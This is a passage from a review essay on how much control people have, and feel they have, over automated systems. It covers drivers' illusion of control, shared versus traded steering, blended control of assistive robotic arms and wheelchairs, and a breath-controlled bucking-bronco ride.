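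Horswill and McKenna suggest that an illusion of control may make drivers comfortable with more risk. Doğan, in a 2006 thesis on Turkish drivers, objects to measuring the illusion by comparing drivers with passengers. Only the driver controls the car, so it would be surprising if people judged the two situations alike. This is a good objection for a single driver. A woman who knows she will brake before the bend can reasonably accept a speed that would worry her as a stranger's passenger, because the stranger might not brake. But most drivers also ride with other drivers, so if nearly all of them expect to be safer at the wheel, many are probably wrong. McKenna's result about accidents therefore seems to be better evidence of an illusion than the result about speed.

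Beliefs about control may also explain less of the judged risk than McKenna thought. Doğan describes a 1994 study in which Harris and Middleton asked people how likely certain events were to happen to themselves, an acquaintance, a friend's friend and a typical student. The likelihood ratings rose at each step, but ratings of how much control each person had did not change with them. Nae, Truța and Cazan (2025), in *Perceived invulnerability in traffic*, surveyed 115 Romanian drivers and found that an illusion of control, a desire for control and a low perception of risk were associated with risky driving. The drivers reported all of this themselves in questionnaires, so it is unclear whether confidence makes people reckless or getting away with recklessness makes them confident.

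If the result about speed carries over to automated cars, a car that copies its owner's driving style might feel too fast to her when she isn't driving. She could want it to go slower without wanting more control over it.

### Why drivers seldom get carsick

Drivers rarely get carsick, although they go round the same bends as their passengers. Rolnick and Lubow tested whether control explains this in *Why is the driver rarely motion sick?* (1991). In each of 22 pairs, one person controlled a nauseating rotation and the head movements, and the other went through the same motion without control. The people in control reported fewer symptoms and a smaller drop in well-being.

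Because both members of a pair underwent the same motion, the difference cannot be due to drivers choosing a gentler ride for themselves. It could still arise because the driver knows that a turn is coming, while her partner finds out when it begins.

Kuiper and colleagues examined this second explanation in *Knowing What's Coming* (2020) by moving 19 people back and forth on a sled that none of them controlled. After 15 minutes, participants felt less ill if the sled had moved in a regular pattern than if its direction or timing had been unpredictable. So being able to predict the motion helps even without control. Control might still add something, which could be tested by comparing people who steer with people who are told about each turn in advance.

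A passenger who feels sick in an automated car may therefore need information more than control. A sound that announces the next bend could help her even though she can't change how the car takes it. If she says she hates having no control, she may want to change what the car does or only to know about it beforehand.

### Feeling like the cause

Psychologists measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects, either by asking people about it or indirectly, by measuring intentional binding. Intentional binding is the tendency to perceive the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. Berberian and colleagues (2012) used both methods with people who supervised a simulated aircraft under different autopilot settings. Participants' sense of agency weakened as the autopilot did more.

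*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work as showing that people's sense of agency tends to fall as automation increases, and that people who do not feel they caused an action are less likely to accept moral responsibility for it. The fall does not seem inevitable. The paper cites a 2021 study by Wen and colleagues of assisted deceleration as evidence that drivers keep their sense of agency when the automation does what they intended.

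This makes the feeling a poor guide to who caused what. If a car slows when its driver would have slowed, she may feel that she did it, even if her foot made no difference. The same was true of the passenger whose car took the shortcut because of its own traffic data.

### Sharing the wheel and taking turns

In many cars on sale, the driver and the machine both steer. Engineers distinguish two ways of arranging this, traded control and shared control, and Sheridan and Verplank described both in the 1978 report that contains their ten levels of automation. In traded control, the person and the machine do the same task at different times. For example, the driver switches on a steering system, watches it, and takes the wheel back when she needs to. In shared control, the person and the machine do the task at the same time.

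The most common form of shared control in cars is haptic, meaning it works through touch. A motor pushes the steering wheel towards the path the computer has chosen. The driver feels this force and can follow it or push against it, and the front wheels follow the steering wheel in either case. Other systems blend the driver's and the computer's commands in software, as some assistive robots do.

Under traded control, the machine exercises control while the driver has at most standby control. Under shared control, both exercise it, so "the driver is steering" and "the car is steering" can both be true.

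Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, swap the two definitions when citing Sheridan and Verplank, although they go on to use "shared" in the normal sense. They also count steering while adaptive cruise control manages the speed as shared control at the level of the task. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, describe the same driver as steering manually and trading control of the speed. This second description is clearer because it separates who controls the steering from who controls the speed.

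### A debate about which is better

These three researchers staged a debate on shared and traded control in their lectures for about ten years before writing it up. The debate starts from six well-known problems with automation. People who supervise a machine may lose track of the traffic or the machine's mode. They may lose their skills, have too little to do and then suddenly too much, or change how they drive because the machine is helping. They may rely on it too much, or find it so annoying that they switch it off.

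Abbink argues that haptic shared control helps with all six. A driver whose hands are on the wheel can feel how the automation is steering, much as a rider feels a horse, so she notices sooner when it goes wrong. His most striking evidence is a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all of those who had been supervising the automation went off the road. Abbink wants drivers to share control for as long as the law holds them responsible when the automation fails. Once it is reliable enough for manufacturers to accept responsibility while it is on, he would prefer traded control.

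De Winter replies that shared control is barely better than driving without help. In a 2017 simulator study by Melman and colleagues, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when they steered alone and 7.4 centimetres when they shared control. They also drove faster with the help, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. With the one-second delay and firm braking assumed earlier, the extra speed adds about 11 metres to the stopping distance, which seems to outweigh being 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre. Melman and colleagues prevented the speeding by weakening the guidance above a certain speed, so the problem may lie in the design rather than in shared control in general.

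De Winter also points out that the driver's intentions sometimes conflict with the system's actions. If the car begins to overtake and the driver means to stay in her lane, she and the system push the wheel in opposite directions. She also can't always tell from the feel of the wheel whether the system is on, because the forces can be too weak to notice when she is already following its path.

De Winter's main argument concerns emergencies. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020) tested automated steering that could swerve round a pedestrian. When it worked and had sole control of the steering, it avoided every collision. When drivers shared control with it, a substantial number still crashed, because they had to steer correctly too. The researchers also made the automation fail on purpose, by doing nothing or by steering into oncoming traffic, and then sole control was worse than shared control.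 De Winter combines these results by assuming that the automation handles 99 per cent of emergencies correctly and steers into traffic in the remaining one per cent. In 1,000 emergencies he would expect 10 collisions with the automation alone, 55 when it guides the driver strongly and 228 when it guides the driver weakly.

The 99 per cent figure is an assumption, although de Winter says automation would still do better at 75 per cent. A bigger problem is that Bhardwaj and colleagues had disconnected the steering wheel in the condition he calls traded control, so the driver could not have taken over. The experiment supports letting a good machine act alone in an emergency, but it does not test whether people can supervise one and take over.

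Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the debate. He defines shared control as covering tasks that either the person or the machine could do alone. Automatic emergency braking may act only about 0.8 seconds before a crash, too late for a person to respond. De Winter accuses him of excluding a counterexample to protect his argument. Abbink seems right that shared control and emergency braking do different jobs. But someone choosing a car will want to know which prevents more deaths, so de Winter's comparison matters even if it falls outside Abbink's definition.

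### Where they agree

Petermeijer, who closes the debate, thinks that Abbink and De Winter both chose evidence that suited them. Abbink has little evidence that sharing control keeps drivers attentive over long periods, since a driver could hold the wheel while thinking about something else. De Winter blames human error for nearly all accidents, but the law makes drivers responsible for controlling their cars, so a car that works as designed hardly ever gets the blame.

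Petermeijer also describes a test-track study in which he and colleagues used the same steering software for traded and shared control. The car drove uncomfortably close to a parked car. Under traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. Under shared control, they could correct the car with the automation still on, but they had to push against the wheel. Both could be annoying, but the drivers preferred shared control.

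The three conclude that the right arrangement depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a simple road, trading control works well because the automation rarely fails and can ask for help early. They mention a Mercedes-Benz system that drove on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h and could give ten seconds' notice, during which the car would travel about 167 metres. In moderately complex traffic, where nobody knows in advance how much time there will be, they prefer sharing control, because the driver can correct a mistake as it happens. In the most complex traffic, she has to drive by herself.

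This is a reasonable compromise, but de Winter and colleagues call their picture of it hypothetical. It also depends on how good the automation is, and they expect traded control to suit more roads as the technology improves.

### Overtaking with a car that misses a motorcyclist

Few experimenters have compared the two arrangements directly. George and colleagues did so at Delft University of Technology with 24 drivers aged 23 to 36, recruited from students and researchers. They studied whether drivers experience meaningful human control and whether their behaviour matches what they report.

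Participants wore a virtual reality headset and held a force-feedback steering wheel. They had no pedals, and the simulated car travelled along a winding two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h. Other traffic moved at 40 km/h, so they repeatedly had to move into the opposite lane to overtake. After some practice, each participant drove once manually, then four times with shared control and four times with traded control, in random order. Each run took under two minutes.

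In each of the eight automated runs, the car steered across a motorcyclist's path as if it had not detected him. It gave no warning and would hit him unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants that the automation was still in development and that they must step in when it behaved unsafely.

The steering software followed the same recorded path under shared and traded control. Under shared control, the driver and the software could turn the wheel together throughout. Under traded control, the software stopped steering completely as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, roughly what a 100-gram weight hanging from the rim would exert. It gradually resumed steering once the driver had relaxed their grip for more than a second.

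So "traded control" covers both this car, which the driver can override with a slight push, and the one in the emergency steering experiment, which did not respond to its driver. The term doesn't specify whether a driver can override the machine or how hard she must push.

After each automated run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". At the end, they described in their own words when they had felt in control and when they had not. The table gives the differences in behaviour in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results vary.

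| What the researchers measured | Shared control compared with traded control | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time to react to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations shorter | Predicted in advance and confirmed |
| Greatest force on the wheel | 0.57 lower | Predicted and confirmed |
| Closest approach to a collision, in time | 0.35 longer, so less critical | Predicted and confirmed |
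| Number of interventions | 1.37 higher | Predicted and confirmed, but counted differently in the two modes |
| Opposing forces, smoothness, steering reversals, departure from the recorded path | No clear difference | Predicted but not confirmed |
| Feeling in control, understanding the car, working together, safety, trust | Higher | Exploratory |
| Feeling responsible, feeling understood by the car | No clear difference | Exploratory |

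The higher ratings for shared control are weaker evidence than the faster reactions. George and colleagues had made no prediction about them and did not correct for the number of comparisons they ran, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The drivers' comments are consistent with the ratings. Some said they felt more in control when they had continuous access to the wheel or could easily overrule the car. Others complained that the wheel turned against their intentions, and one missed being able to change the speed.

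### How ready supervising drivers are to step in

The reaction times are direct evidence about standby control. The drivers under traded control were supervising, since the machine steered until they intervened, and they took longer to respond to the same failure. The difference was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, and agrees with the result of Flemisch and colleagues, whose supervising drivers went off the road at the curve.

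Some of the gap may come from how George and colleagues measured a response. They recorded a response under shared control when the driver's force began to oppose the machine's, and under traded control when her force took the wheel away from the machine. A driver already holding the wheel firmly may reach the first point sooner without noticing the danger any earlier. Using the same measure in both conditions, such as the moment the driver first looks at the motorcyclist, would help.

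The traded system also had no warning sounds or requests to take over, which many real systems have. The result therefore applies to silent failures, in which the machine does not detect that anything is wrong. Pettit's "alarm bells" are also least likely to ring in these failures.

On the other hand, the experiment probably makes supervising drivers look more ready than they are on real roads. Participants expected mistakes and met one in each automated run. A commuter whose car has steered correctly for six months has much less reason to keep watching. De Winter and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Wickens and others that the better automation performs in ordinary conditions, the worse the consequences when it fails. A two-minute run cannot test this because the driver has no time to get used to a reliable car.

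De Winter and colleagues note that some drivers become more aware of the traffic when a machine steers, apparently because they use their spare capacity to look around. This tends to happen when they have a reason to stay attentive. Anyone who claims that a supervising driver has standby control therefore has to consider her motives and habits as well as her access to the wheel.

### When drivers' ratings and reactions disagree

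George and colleagues found that slower reactions went with higher ratings of control, once they had allowed for the difference between shared and traded control. They had expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control.

They consider whether confident drivers had become complacent and so reacted late, but they doubt it because shared control produced higher ratings and faster reactions than traded control. This doesn't rule out complacency, because shared control might make everyone faster and more confident while the most confident drivers within each arrangement are still the slowest. Similarly, a better teacher might make a whole class more confident and better at maths, even if the most confident pupils in each class do less homework.

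Their other explanation is that a late reaction requires a larger correction. A driver who wrenches the wheel at the last moment is well aware that she changed what the car did, whereas she might hardly have noticed a small adjustment made earlier. If this is right, drivers feel more in control when they have let the danger grow before reacting.

The result could also be due to chance. George and colleagues tested 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour, each at the five per cent significance level, so they would expect an average of 0.75 significant results even if none of the links existed. They found two, and the one between slow reactions and felt control (p = 0.014) is the less secure.

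The other is more convincing, with a p-value of 0.001, and is in the direction the researchers had predicted. The less the driver and the machine pushed against each other, the more she felt that the car understood her intentions. The car did not understand them, because it followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand, whoever was driving. George and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that designers could make drivers feel understood by tuning the forces in the wheel.

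This is a problem for using such ratings as evidence of meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the car to respond to the driver's reasons, but here drivers could feel that it did when it only happened to agree with them. The researchers themselves say that feeling in control does not show that the conditions for meaningful human control are met. A manufacturer could improve its ratings by making the wheel feel more cooperative without giving the driver any more influence.

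Felt responsibility has the same weakness. Participants felt responsible under both arrangements, and George and colleagues think that telling them they were responsible was enough to make them feel it, even where the system limited what they could do. The researchers connect this result with a 2022 study by Beckers and colleagues, which found that people blame drivers of partially automated cars for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Drivers may also blame themselves for such crashes, but that does not show they could have prevented them.

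A researcher could measure drivers' influence, rather than their feeling of it, by varying what they want, as in the earlier test for telling control from trust. She could ask one group to pass the motorcyclist with plenty of room and another to stay behind him, then compare how well each group succeeds under the two arrangements. Ratings would still be useful, because drivers who don't know they have influence may not use it.

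In every failure that George and colleagues staged, the driver was right and the car was wrong. They say future experiments should also cover cases in which the automation does better than the person, such as when it detects a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. Lucy, who could not see the wreck in the fog, was in that situation. An experimenter could put drivers in the same situation and ask them, before and after telling them about the wreck, how much control they felt they had when the car stopped responding to them.

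## Trials of assistive robots and wheelchairs

The drivers in these experiments could all have steered without help. Assistive devices are a harder case because many people who use robotic arms or powered wheelchairs cannot do the task alone. Someone who cannot lift a fork eats only when a caregiver or a machine lifts it for her. If a robot plans every movement of the fork, she has very little control over the motion, but she may be able to decide when to take the next bite. Help with movement can therefore increase her control over daily life while reducing her control over each motion.

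People don't always welcome this exchange. *Wheelchair as a nexus* (2026) reports interviews with older stroke survivors in China. One man in a nursing home worried that he would not be able to control an electric wheelchair. He felt a manual one was safer, but found it troublesome to need a caregiver's help every time he used it.

Full manual control is often impractical. A robotic arm has to move along three axes and rotate its gripper about three, but a joystick usually has only two or three axes, so the user has to keep switching between modes. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), one man said he needed about 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth with an arm that had no automation. The researchers' own robot took a minute and a half on average.

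The signals people with motor impairments can give are also often noisy and tiring to produce, as *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) points out. *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics* (2018) lists how this could affect a wheelchair user's joystick input. A tremor adds a regular oscillation, fatigue makes the driving more irregular, and muscle weakness pulls the chair to one side. A wheelchair that followed such input exactly would often go where its user did not want to go.

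### Adding two commands together

Engineers commonly combine the user's command with the machine's by taking a weighted average. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, set out the general approach, and its simplest version is

command = (1 − α) × user's input + α × machine's input

The weight α runs from 0, where only the user's input counts, to 1, where only the machine's does.

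Suppose a woman pushes her joystick to move a robotic arm right at 10 centimetres per second (+10), while the software commands it to move left at 4 (−4). At α = 0.5 the arm moves at 5 − 2 = +3, which is the direction she wants but less than a third of the speed. At α = 0.8 it moves at 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, so it goes left although she is pushing right. The direction changes at an α of about 0.71, where the two commands cancel.

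At α = 0.8, she has some influence over the arm, because it would move left at 3.2 if she let go and her pushing slows it to 1.2. But she would need an input of +16 to stop it. If her joystick only goes up to 10, she can neither stop the arm nor move it to the right, so by Dennett's definition she does not control its direction as long as the software's command stays the same. It would therefore be misleading to say that she has 20 per cent of the control. At α = 0.5 she does control the direction, but only while she keeps pushing, since the arm would drift left at 2 if she stopped.

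Some designers cap α to protect the user. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) limits it to 0.8, so that the human "always has some control". But in the example, the arm moves against the user when α is 0.8. At that value, even her strongest push moves the arm her way only if the opposing command is weaker than 2.5.

Suppose there are two cups on the table, and the software predicts that she wants the left one. If the prediction is correct and she pushed right because she misjudged where the gripper was, the arm is bringing her the cup she wants. She gains control over the outcome even though the arm moves against her hand. If she wants the right cup, the same numbers and the same motion take the arm away from it. So the value of α doesn't determine whether she controls which cup she gets.

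A correct prediction is not quite enough for control either. If the software always sends the arm to the nearest cup, it fails the earlier test for telling control from trust, because the arm would have gone there whatever she wanted.

Averaging two sensible commands can produce a bad one. If a wheelchair is heading for a post and the user steers left while the software steers right by the same amount, giving the commands equal weight sends the chair straight into the post. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) makes the general point that blending two parties' actions can be worse than following either party alone.

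Many systems raise α as the software becomes more confident about the user's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from a user study that the weighting should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is. But *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) notes that the user often loses authority when the software's confidence is high. This leaves her least able to correct the software when it is confident but wrong.

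Another method treats the joystick as evidence of what the user wants and lets the software alone command the motors, with no averaging. According to *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023), users report feeling less comfortable with this method, even where it performs better. This may be because the joystick then works more like a spoken request than like a pedal.

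### An arm that obeys or an arm that fetches

In an early trial, automation improved performance but not satisfaction. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) describes the trial, which involved ten people with spinal cord injuries, most of whom could not pick up any of the test objects without help. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), a journal article, appears to report the same trial.

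The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. The manual group directed each movement and turn of the gripper. The automatic group clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm moved to it and grasped it. Over three weekly sessions, both groups fetched six objects from two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor.

The automatic group was faster and needed fewer commands, but the manual group rated the device's effect on their lives higher, averaging 2.19 against the automatic group's 2.00 on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers had expected the automatic group to be more satisfied. In interviews, participants said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but also liked being in charge in manual mode.

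The difference of 0.19 is weak evidence because it is small compared with the spread of scores in the automatic group (a standard deviation of 0.67), and the 2010 report includes no test of whether chance could explain it. The automatic group also scored slightly higher on the self-esteem part of the scale. Each person used only one mode, so the trial did not measure which mode people preferred. It does show that making a device faster does not necessarily make people happier with it.

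Kim and colleagues also found that people in the automatic group who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while in the manual group the link was weak (−0.30). They concluded that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's. This may be true, but clicks also meant different things in the two groups. A manual user expects to give many commands, whereas an automatic user who has to click again has probably just watched the arm fail. When the automatic arm worked at its best, the two groups were about equally satisfied.

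### Being fed by a robot

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied how much people want to decide while a robot feeds them. Ten people with mobility impairments tried the robot in a laboratory, and eight more watched videos in which an actor used it. In the setting where the robot had the least autonomy, the user chose whether the fork should go into the food straight or at an angle, how the robot should offer it, and when the robot should approach. The other settings automated one of these three decisions. In some trials the researchers made the robot commit an error on purpose.

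Participants showed no statistically significant preference between the settings, but there were too few of them to conclude that people are indifferent. Automating one decision also left the user with two others to make, and participants did not find it less effort. The study did not test control over motion, because the robot planned and carried out every movement even in the setting with the least autonomy.

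The comments show more clearly what people wanted to control. A man with a very high neck injury disliked going through the meal step by step. He wanted to give one command and let the robot decide the rest, but added that "what I do want to control is the speed". Another man, whose joints are stiff from arthrogryposis, preferred the autonomous mode unless something went wrong. If the robot failed to pick up the food, he wanted it to ask him how to proceed.

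Participants rated voice control higher when eating alone and a touchscreen or switch higher when eating with a companion, partly because talking to the robot interrupted the conversation.

Participants said they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30 per cent of the time and failing to bring it to the mouth properly about 25 per cent of the time. None of them noticed a deliberate extra delay of five seconds before the robot approached. Such a delay hardly matters during a meal, although it made the stop button useless to the passenger who saw a child in the road.

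### Wheelchairs that steer and brake

A wheelchair can leave its user in control and intervene only near obstacles. In *SWADAPT1*, Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of module with 23 regular users of electric wheelchairs. It stopped the chair about 15 centimetres from an obstacle straight ahead and steered round one approached at an angle. Neither the users nor the observers were told when the module was on.

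On the hardest of three circuits, 61 per cent of users hit something without the module and 39 per cent with it. The average number of collisions fell from 2 to 0.65, but individual results varied. With the module, eleven people had fewer collisions, five had more and seven had the same number. Users also took about five seconds longer over a course of nearly three minutes, although according to the paper's summary there was no loss of speed. Their satisfaction and mental workload did not differ significantly.

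The module may have taken little control away from users because most of them seldom want to hit a wall. It could still get in the way of someone who pushes doors open with her footrest. Users could also stop the chair by letting go of the joystick, an ability that the blending rule doesn't guarantee. Leblong and colleagues excluded people who had trouble driving, for safety, so they did not test the module on those who might need it most.

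More recent studies have tested wheelchairs that do more of the driving themselves, but not with the intended users either. In *CoNav Chair* (2025), people with no wheelchair experience tried manual, shared and autonomous driving. Shared and autonomous driving both differed significantly from manual driving on a measure of the chair's path, but not from each other. The researchers took this as a sign that sharing control lightens the driver's burden. The benefit could be much smaller for an expert driver.

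*Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception* (2026) reports that 20 able-bodied people in their twenties preferred an autonomous wheelchair to travel at about 5 km/h and to brake at 0.4 to 0.6 m/s². At 0.5 m/s², the chair would need 1.9 metres to stop from that speed. If someone stepped out one metre ahead, it would have to brake about twice as hard. A rider with weak trunk muscles might find even the preferred braking too abrupt, so a manufacturer should not adopt these figures for everyone.

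### Does better performance win people over?

In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) had twelve wheelchair users each try both kinds of control. The participants used a robotic arm to fetch a drink, which took six steps, and to make popcorn, which took ten. In manual mode, they did everything by joystick. In the other mode, they moved the arm near an object and tapped a circle on a screen, and the software did the fine positioning. The researchers call this shared control, although the user and the software mostly took turns.

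The assisted mode was generally faster, succeeded more often and significantly reduced the workload people reported, but only six of the twelve participants preferred it. Five preferred manual control and one had no preference. Everyone used the assisted mode first in each task, so practice may have made the manual mode look better, or tiredness may have made it look worse. Twelve people are too few to establish which mode most wheelchair users would choose, but the result shows that designers can't assume people will prefer the mode that makes a task easier.

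Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, gave users a dial for α. The 24 participants came from a general research pool, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. They used a joystick to guide a robotic arm to objects. The software blended their direction with the straight line to the object, but the joystick set the speed, so the arm didn't move unless the user was pushing the joystick, even at α = 1.

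When the researchers set α, participants felt less in control at higher values, although the arm took shorter paths. Collier and colleagues suggest measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement as a clue to how much in control the user feels. In the earlier example, the angle is zero at α = 0.5 and 180 degrees at α = 0.8.

When participants set α themselves, it stayed at or close to 0.5 in 54 per cent of the 192 trials, but the dial started at 0.5, so many people may have left it alone. The extremes are more informative because participants had to move the dial to reach them. They chose an α of about 1 in 20 per cent of trials and an α of 0 in only 5 per cent. Some people evidently accepted feeling less in control to get more help, at least with an arm they would use for an afternoon. Collier and colleagues warn that people with disabilities may experience agency differently.

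### Ten meals at home

In most of these trials the researchers chose the task, so participants had little say over what the arm was for. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues gave users more choice in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025). Five people with motor impairments and a community researcher, who is paralysed and helped design the system, each ate a meal of their choice with the robot on a university campus. Most of them felt more independent with the robot than with a caregiver, and more in control of what they ate and when. The community researcher then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days.

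He still chose each bite by tapping on a picture of his plate, and he could pause or redirect the robot at any time. He also adjusted the positions the arm moved through to keep it clear of his laptop. But when the researchers discussed letting him customise the model the robot used to avoid collisions, he told them to "totally automate that".

He changed his mind about other functions as conditions changed. When the light was good, he let the robot find his face and bring the fork to his mouth. When bad lighting made it less accurate, he didn't want it "nearing my eyes", so he steered the arm himself. This took many commands until he found a resting position from which one button press would bring the fork to his mouth. If the robot had trouble picking up food, he sometimes let it move above the plate, paused it, and controlled the rest himself.

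This is the most detailed evidence on which functions a user keeps, but it comes from one man who had worked on the system. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes a second five-day home trial, which involved two community researchers and a robot called FEAST that users instruct in ordinary speech or text.

Researchers are asking more specific questions. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) covers how people with paralysis want a kitchen robot to behave, including how fast it should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. A hidden operator controlled the robot's arm to keep its performance consistent, so their preferences may not hold for a robot that sometimes drops things.

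### Ability, fatigue and the cost of a mistake

People with more severe impairments may be willing to hand over more decisions, and the feeding study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives this some support. Participants with greater limitations rated the robot as significantly more useful, and also gave higher ratings on the questions about control, effort and daily use. However, there were only six of these participants, and they could rate the robot highly without wanting to give up decisions. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) cites earlier research in which preferences also varied with age, living arrangements and familiarity with technology.

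None of these trials measured whether people want more help as they tire. They probably do, since each manual command takes effort, and someone might want to steer the arm at breakfast but not after a day's work. A dial could accommodate this, unlike a fixed α, but Collier and colleagues suspect that the mental effort of using theirs discouraged people, and tired users may have even less energy for it.

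People can also lose the use of a control for reasons other than fatigue. Some participants in the study by Nanavati and colleagues gave commands by voice or with a mouth joystick, which they couldn't do while chewing. They then had to rely on the robot waiting or on a separate emergency stop button.

How much harm a mistake could do seems to explain many of the choices people made. A robot that misses a piece of broccoli can try again, but one that gets the position of a face wrong could injure an eye. The community researcher let the robot control the approach to his face when it was reliable and took control back when it was not, roughly as one would expect of someone who cares about the result and not about steering for its own sake. Some of the five people who preferred manual control in the kitchen may have cared about steering too.

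Control over a single bite also depends on the people who get the robot ready. At home, the researchers set it up and cut the food before each meal. The community researcher expected that if the preparation took his caregivers too long, they would offer to feed him themselves, which he thought would be reasonable.

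## Studies of amusement rides

Roller coaster riders give up control over how their own bodies move and usually enjoy the ride, unlike users of feeding robots, who want more control over their meals. Some riders may put up with the lack of control for the sake of the speed, but for many, being unable to stop the train seems to be part of the fun. A passenger's lack of control therefore does not show that she is missing anything.

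Riders used to have a little more influence over rides. Marshall, Rowland and colleagues (2011) explain in *Breath Control of Amusement Rides* that operators of the earliest fairground rides adjusted the speed and duration to riders' excitement and fear, especially their screams. Later, computer-controlled rides brought bigger thrills and larger crowds, but gave everyone the same experience. Marshall and colleagues wanted a ride to respond to its rider again, so they built one that did and asked people what it was like to lose control of it.

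### A ride that moves with its rider's breathing

A bucking bronco is a mechanical mount that spins and rocks until its rider falls onto an inflatable mat. An operator normally controls it with a joystick and two dials. For the Broncomatic, the researchers had a computer move the joystick and dials, using readings from an elastic strap around the rider's chest.

In a later paper, *Contesting control*, Benford, Ramchurn and colleagues (2020) return to the study and report that breathing in turned the ride left and breathing out turned it right. (Marshall and colleagues describe the turn on breathing in as clockwise, which would be to the right if seen from above.) Faster breathing made the ride spin faster, and holding one's breath stopped it.

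The first two levels lasted 30 seconds each, and on the second the ride turned faster for the same amount of breathing. On the third level it turned faster still and began to buck, and the level lasted until the rider fell off. Riders scored points for breathing, but the more they breathed, the harder it was to stay on. Being thrown about also made them breathe harder, which made the ride throw them about more.

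In three trials, 43 people took a total of 72 rides. They were passers-by near a café, volunteers at a student event and eight friends who rode repeatedly in the laboratory. The researchers recorded the riders' breathing and interviewed them after each ride. The median ride lasted 66 seconds, and about two thirds reached the third level.

### Tactics, and the moment when the breath gives out

Many riders tried to breathe steadily, and some drew on what they had learned in martial arts or rugby. One kept to 26 breaths a minute until 12 seconds into the third level, then lost the rhythm and fell off. Others noticed that points were easier to earn at the start. One of them took 61 breaths a minute on the first level and then slowed to 26, but felt dizzy and fell off soon after the third level began. Some stopped trying to control their breathing and clung on. One of them lasted a minute on the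 third level while breathing wildly.

Riders had the most direct control when they held their breath, but only briefly. They did this when a new level began or when they were about to fall, and the ride stopped while they regained their balance. One rider held his breath for ten seconds. However, the longer riders waited, the harder they had to breathe afterwards, and the faster the ride spun. They could feel their control running out as they held their breath. Benford and colleagues think this was perhaps the most rewarding moment of the ride, and compare it to waiting for the drop on a roller coaster.

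Spectators also influenced the ride by changing how riders breathed. When a friend with no access to the machine told one rider to laugh, or not to laugh, the rider smiled, breathed more deeply and began to spin faster.

### A ride can respond without being under control

When asked whether the ride was responding to them, 35 riders were sure that it was and three could not tell. But only nine felt completely in control, and another 16 felt in control for part of the ride. One rider described the second level as "in the middle, between me and the machine".

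Of 41 riders, 20 said they had lost control of their breathing, 12 said they had not and nine were uncertain. By Dennett's definition, a rider who cannot breathe as she wants does not control the spin, even if the computer follows her breathing perfectly. So to judge whether someone controls a machine, we need to know whether she can operate its controls in the conditions the machine creates. The motors also responded with a slight delay, which made one rider feel less than fully in control.

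All but one of the riders were very positive about the ride, and the exception had a hangover. However, this does not show that losing control made it enjoyable. The riders were volunteers, and the researchers did not pay them, partly to avoid tempting anyone who would otherwise be too scared. The study also had no comparison group. A second group could ride the same bronco while it replayed the movements that other people's breathing had produced, as Rolnick and Lubow gave pairs of people the same motion in their study of sickness. If both groups enjoyed the ride equally, the contest for control would explain little of the fun.

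### Surrender, self-awareness and looseness

Benford and colleagues developed a general framework from the Broncomatic and two other artworks. One was a 17-minute film that cut between reality and a dream whenever the viewer blinked. One viewer avoided blinking for two minutes to prolong a scene, while others became absorbed and forgot they had any control. The other artwork was a piece for a piano that can play itself, in which the pianist's success at certain passages determined what came next.

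The framework has three dimensions:

- **Surrender of control** runs from "voluntary", where people control their own body, the system or both, to "involuntary", where they control neither.
- **Self-awareness of control** is how far people notice how much control they have.
- **Looseness of control** is how imprecisely or unpredictably the person's actions and the system's responses are connected.

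How much control people have and how aware they are of it can vary separately. An expert pianist controls each key without thinking about it, whereas a bronco rider who is running out of breath is acutely aware that she is about to lose control. Studio Go Go's *Bucking Bronco* describes another ride that draws attention to breathing, a powered swing called *Breathless* whose riders wear gas masks fitted with sensors. Control of the Broncomatic became looser as the riders twisted about, because its chest strap, which had worked well at first, became less accurate.

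Benford and colleagues also describe "journeys" through these dimensions, since people gain and lose control during a single ride. The idea is useful because the question of time has to cover when during the ride a person is supposed to be in control, as well as how quickly she can act.

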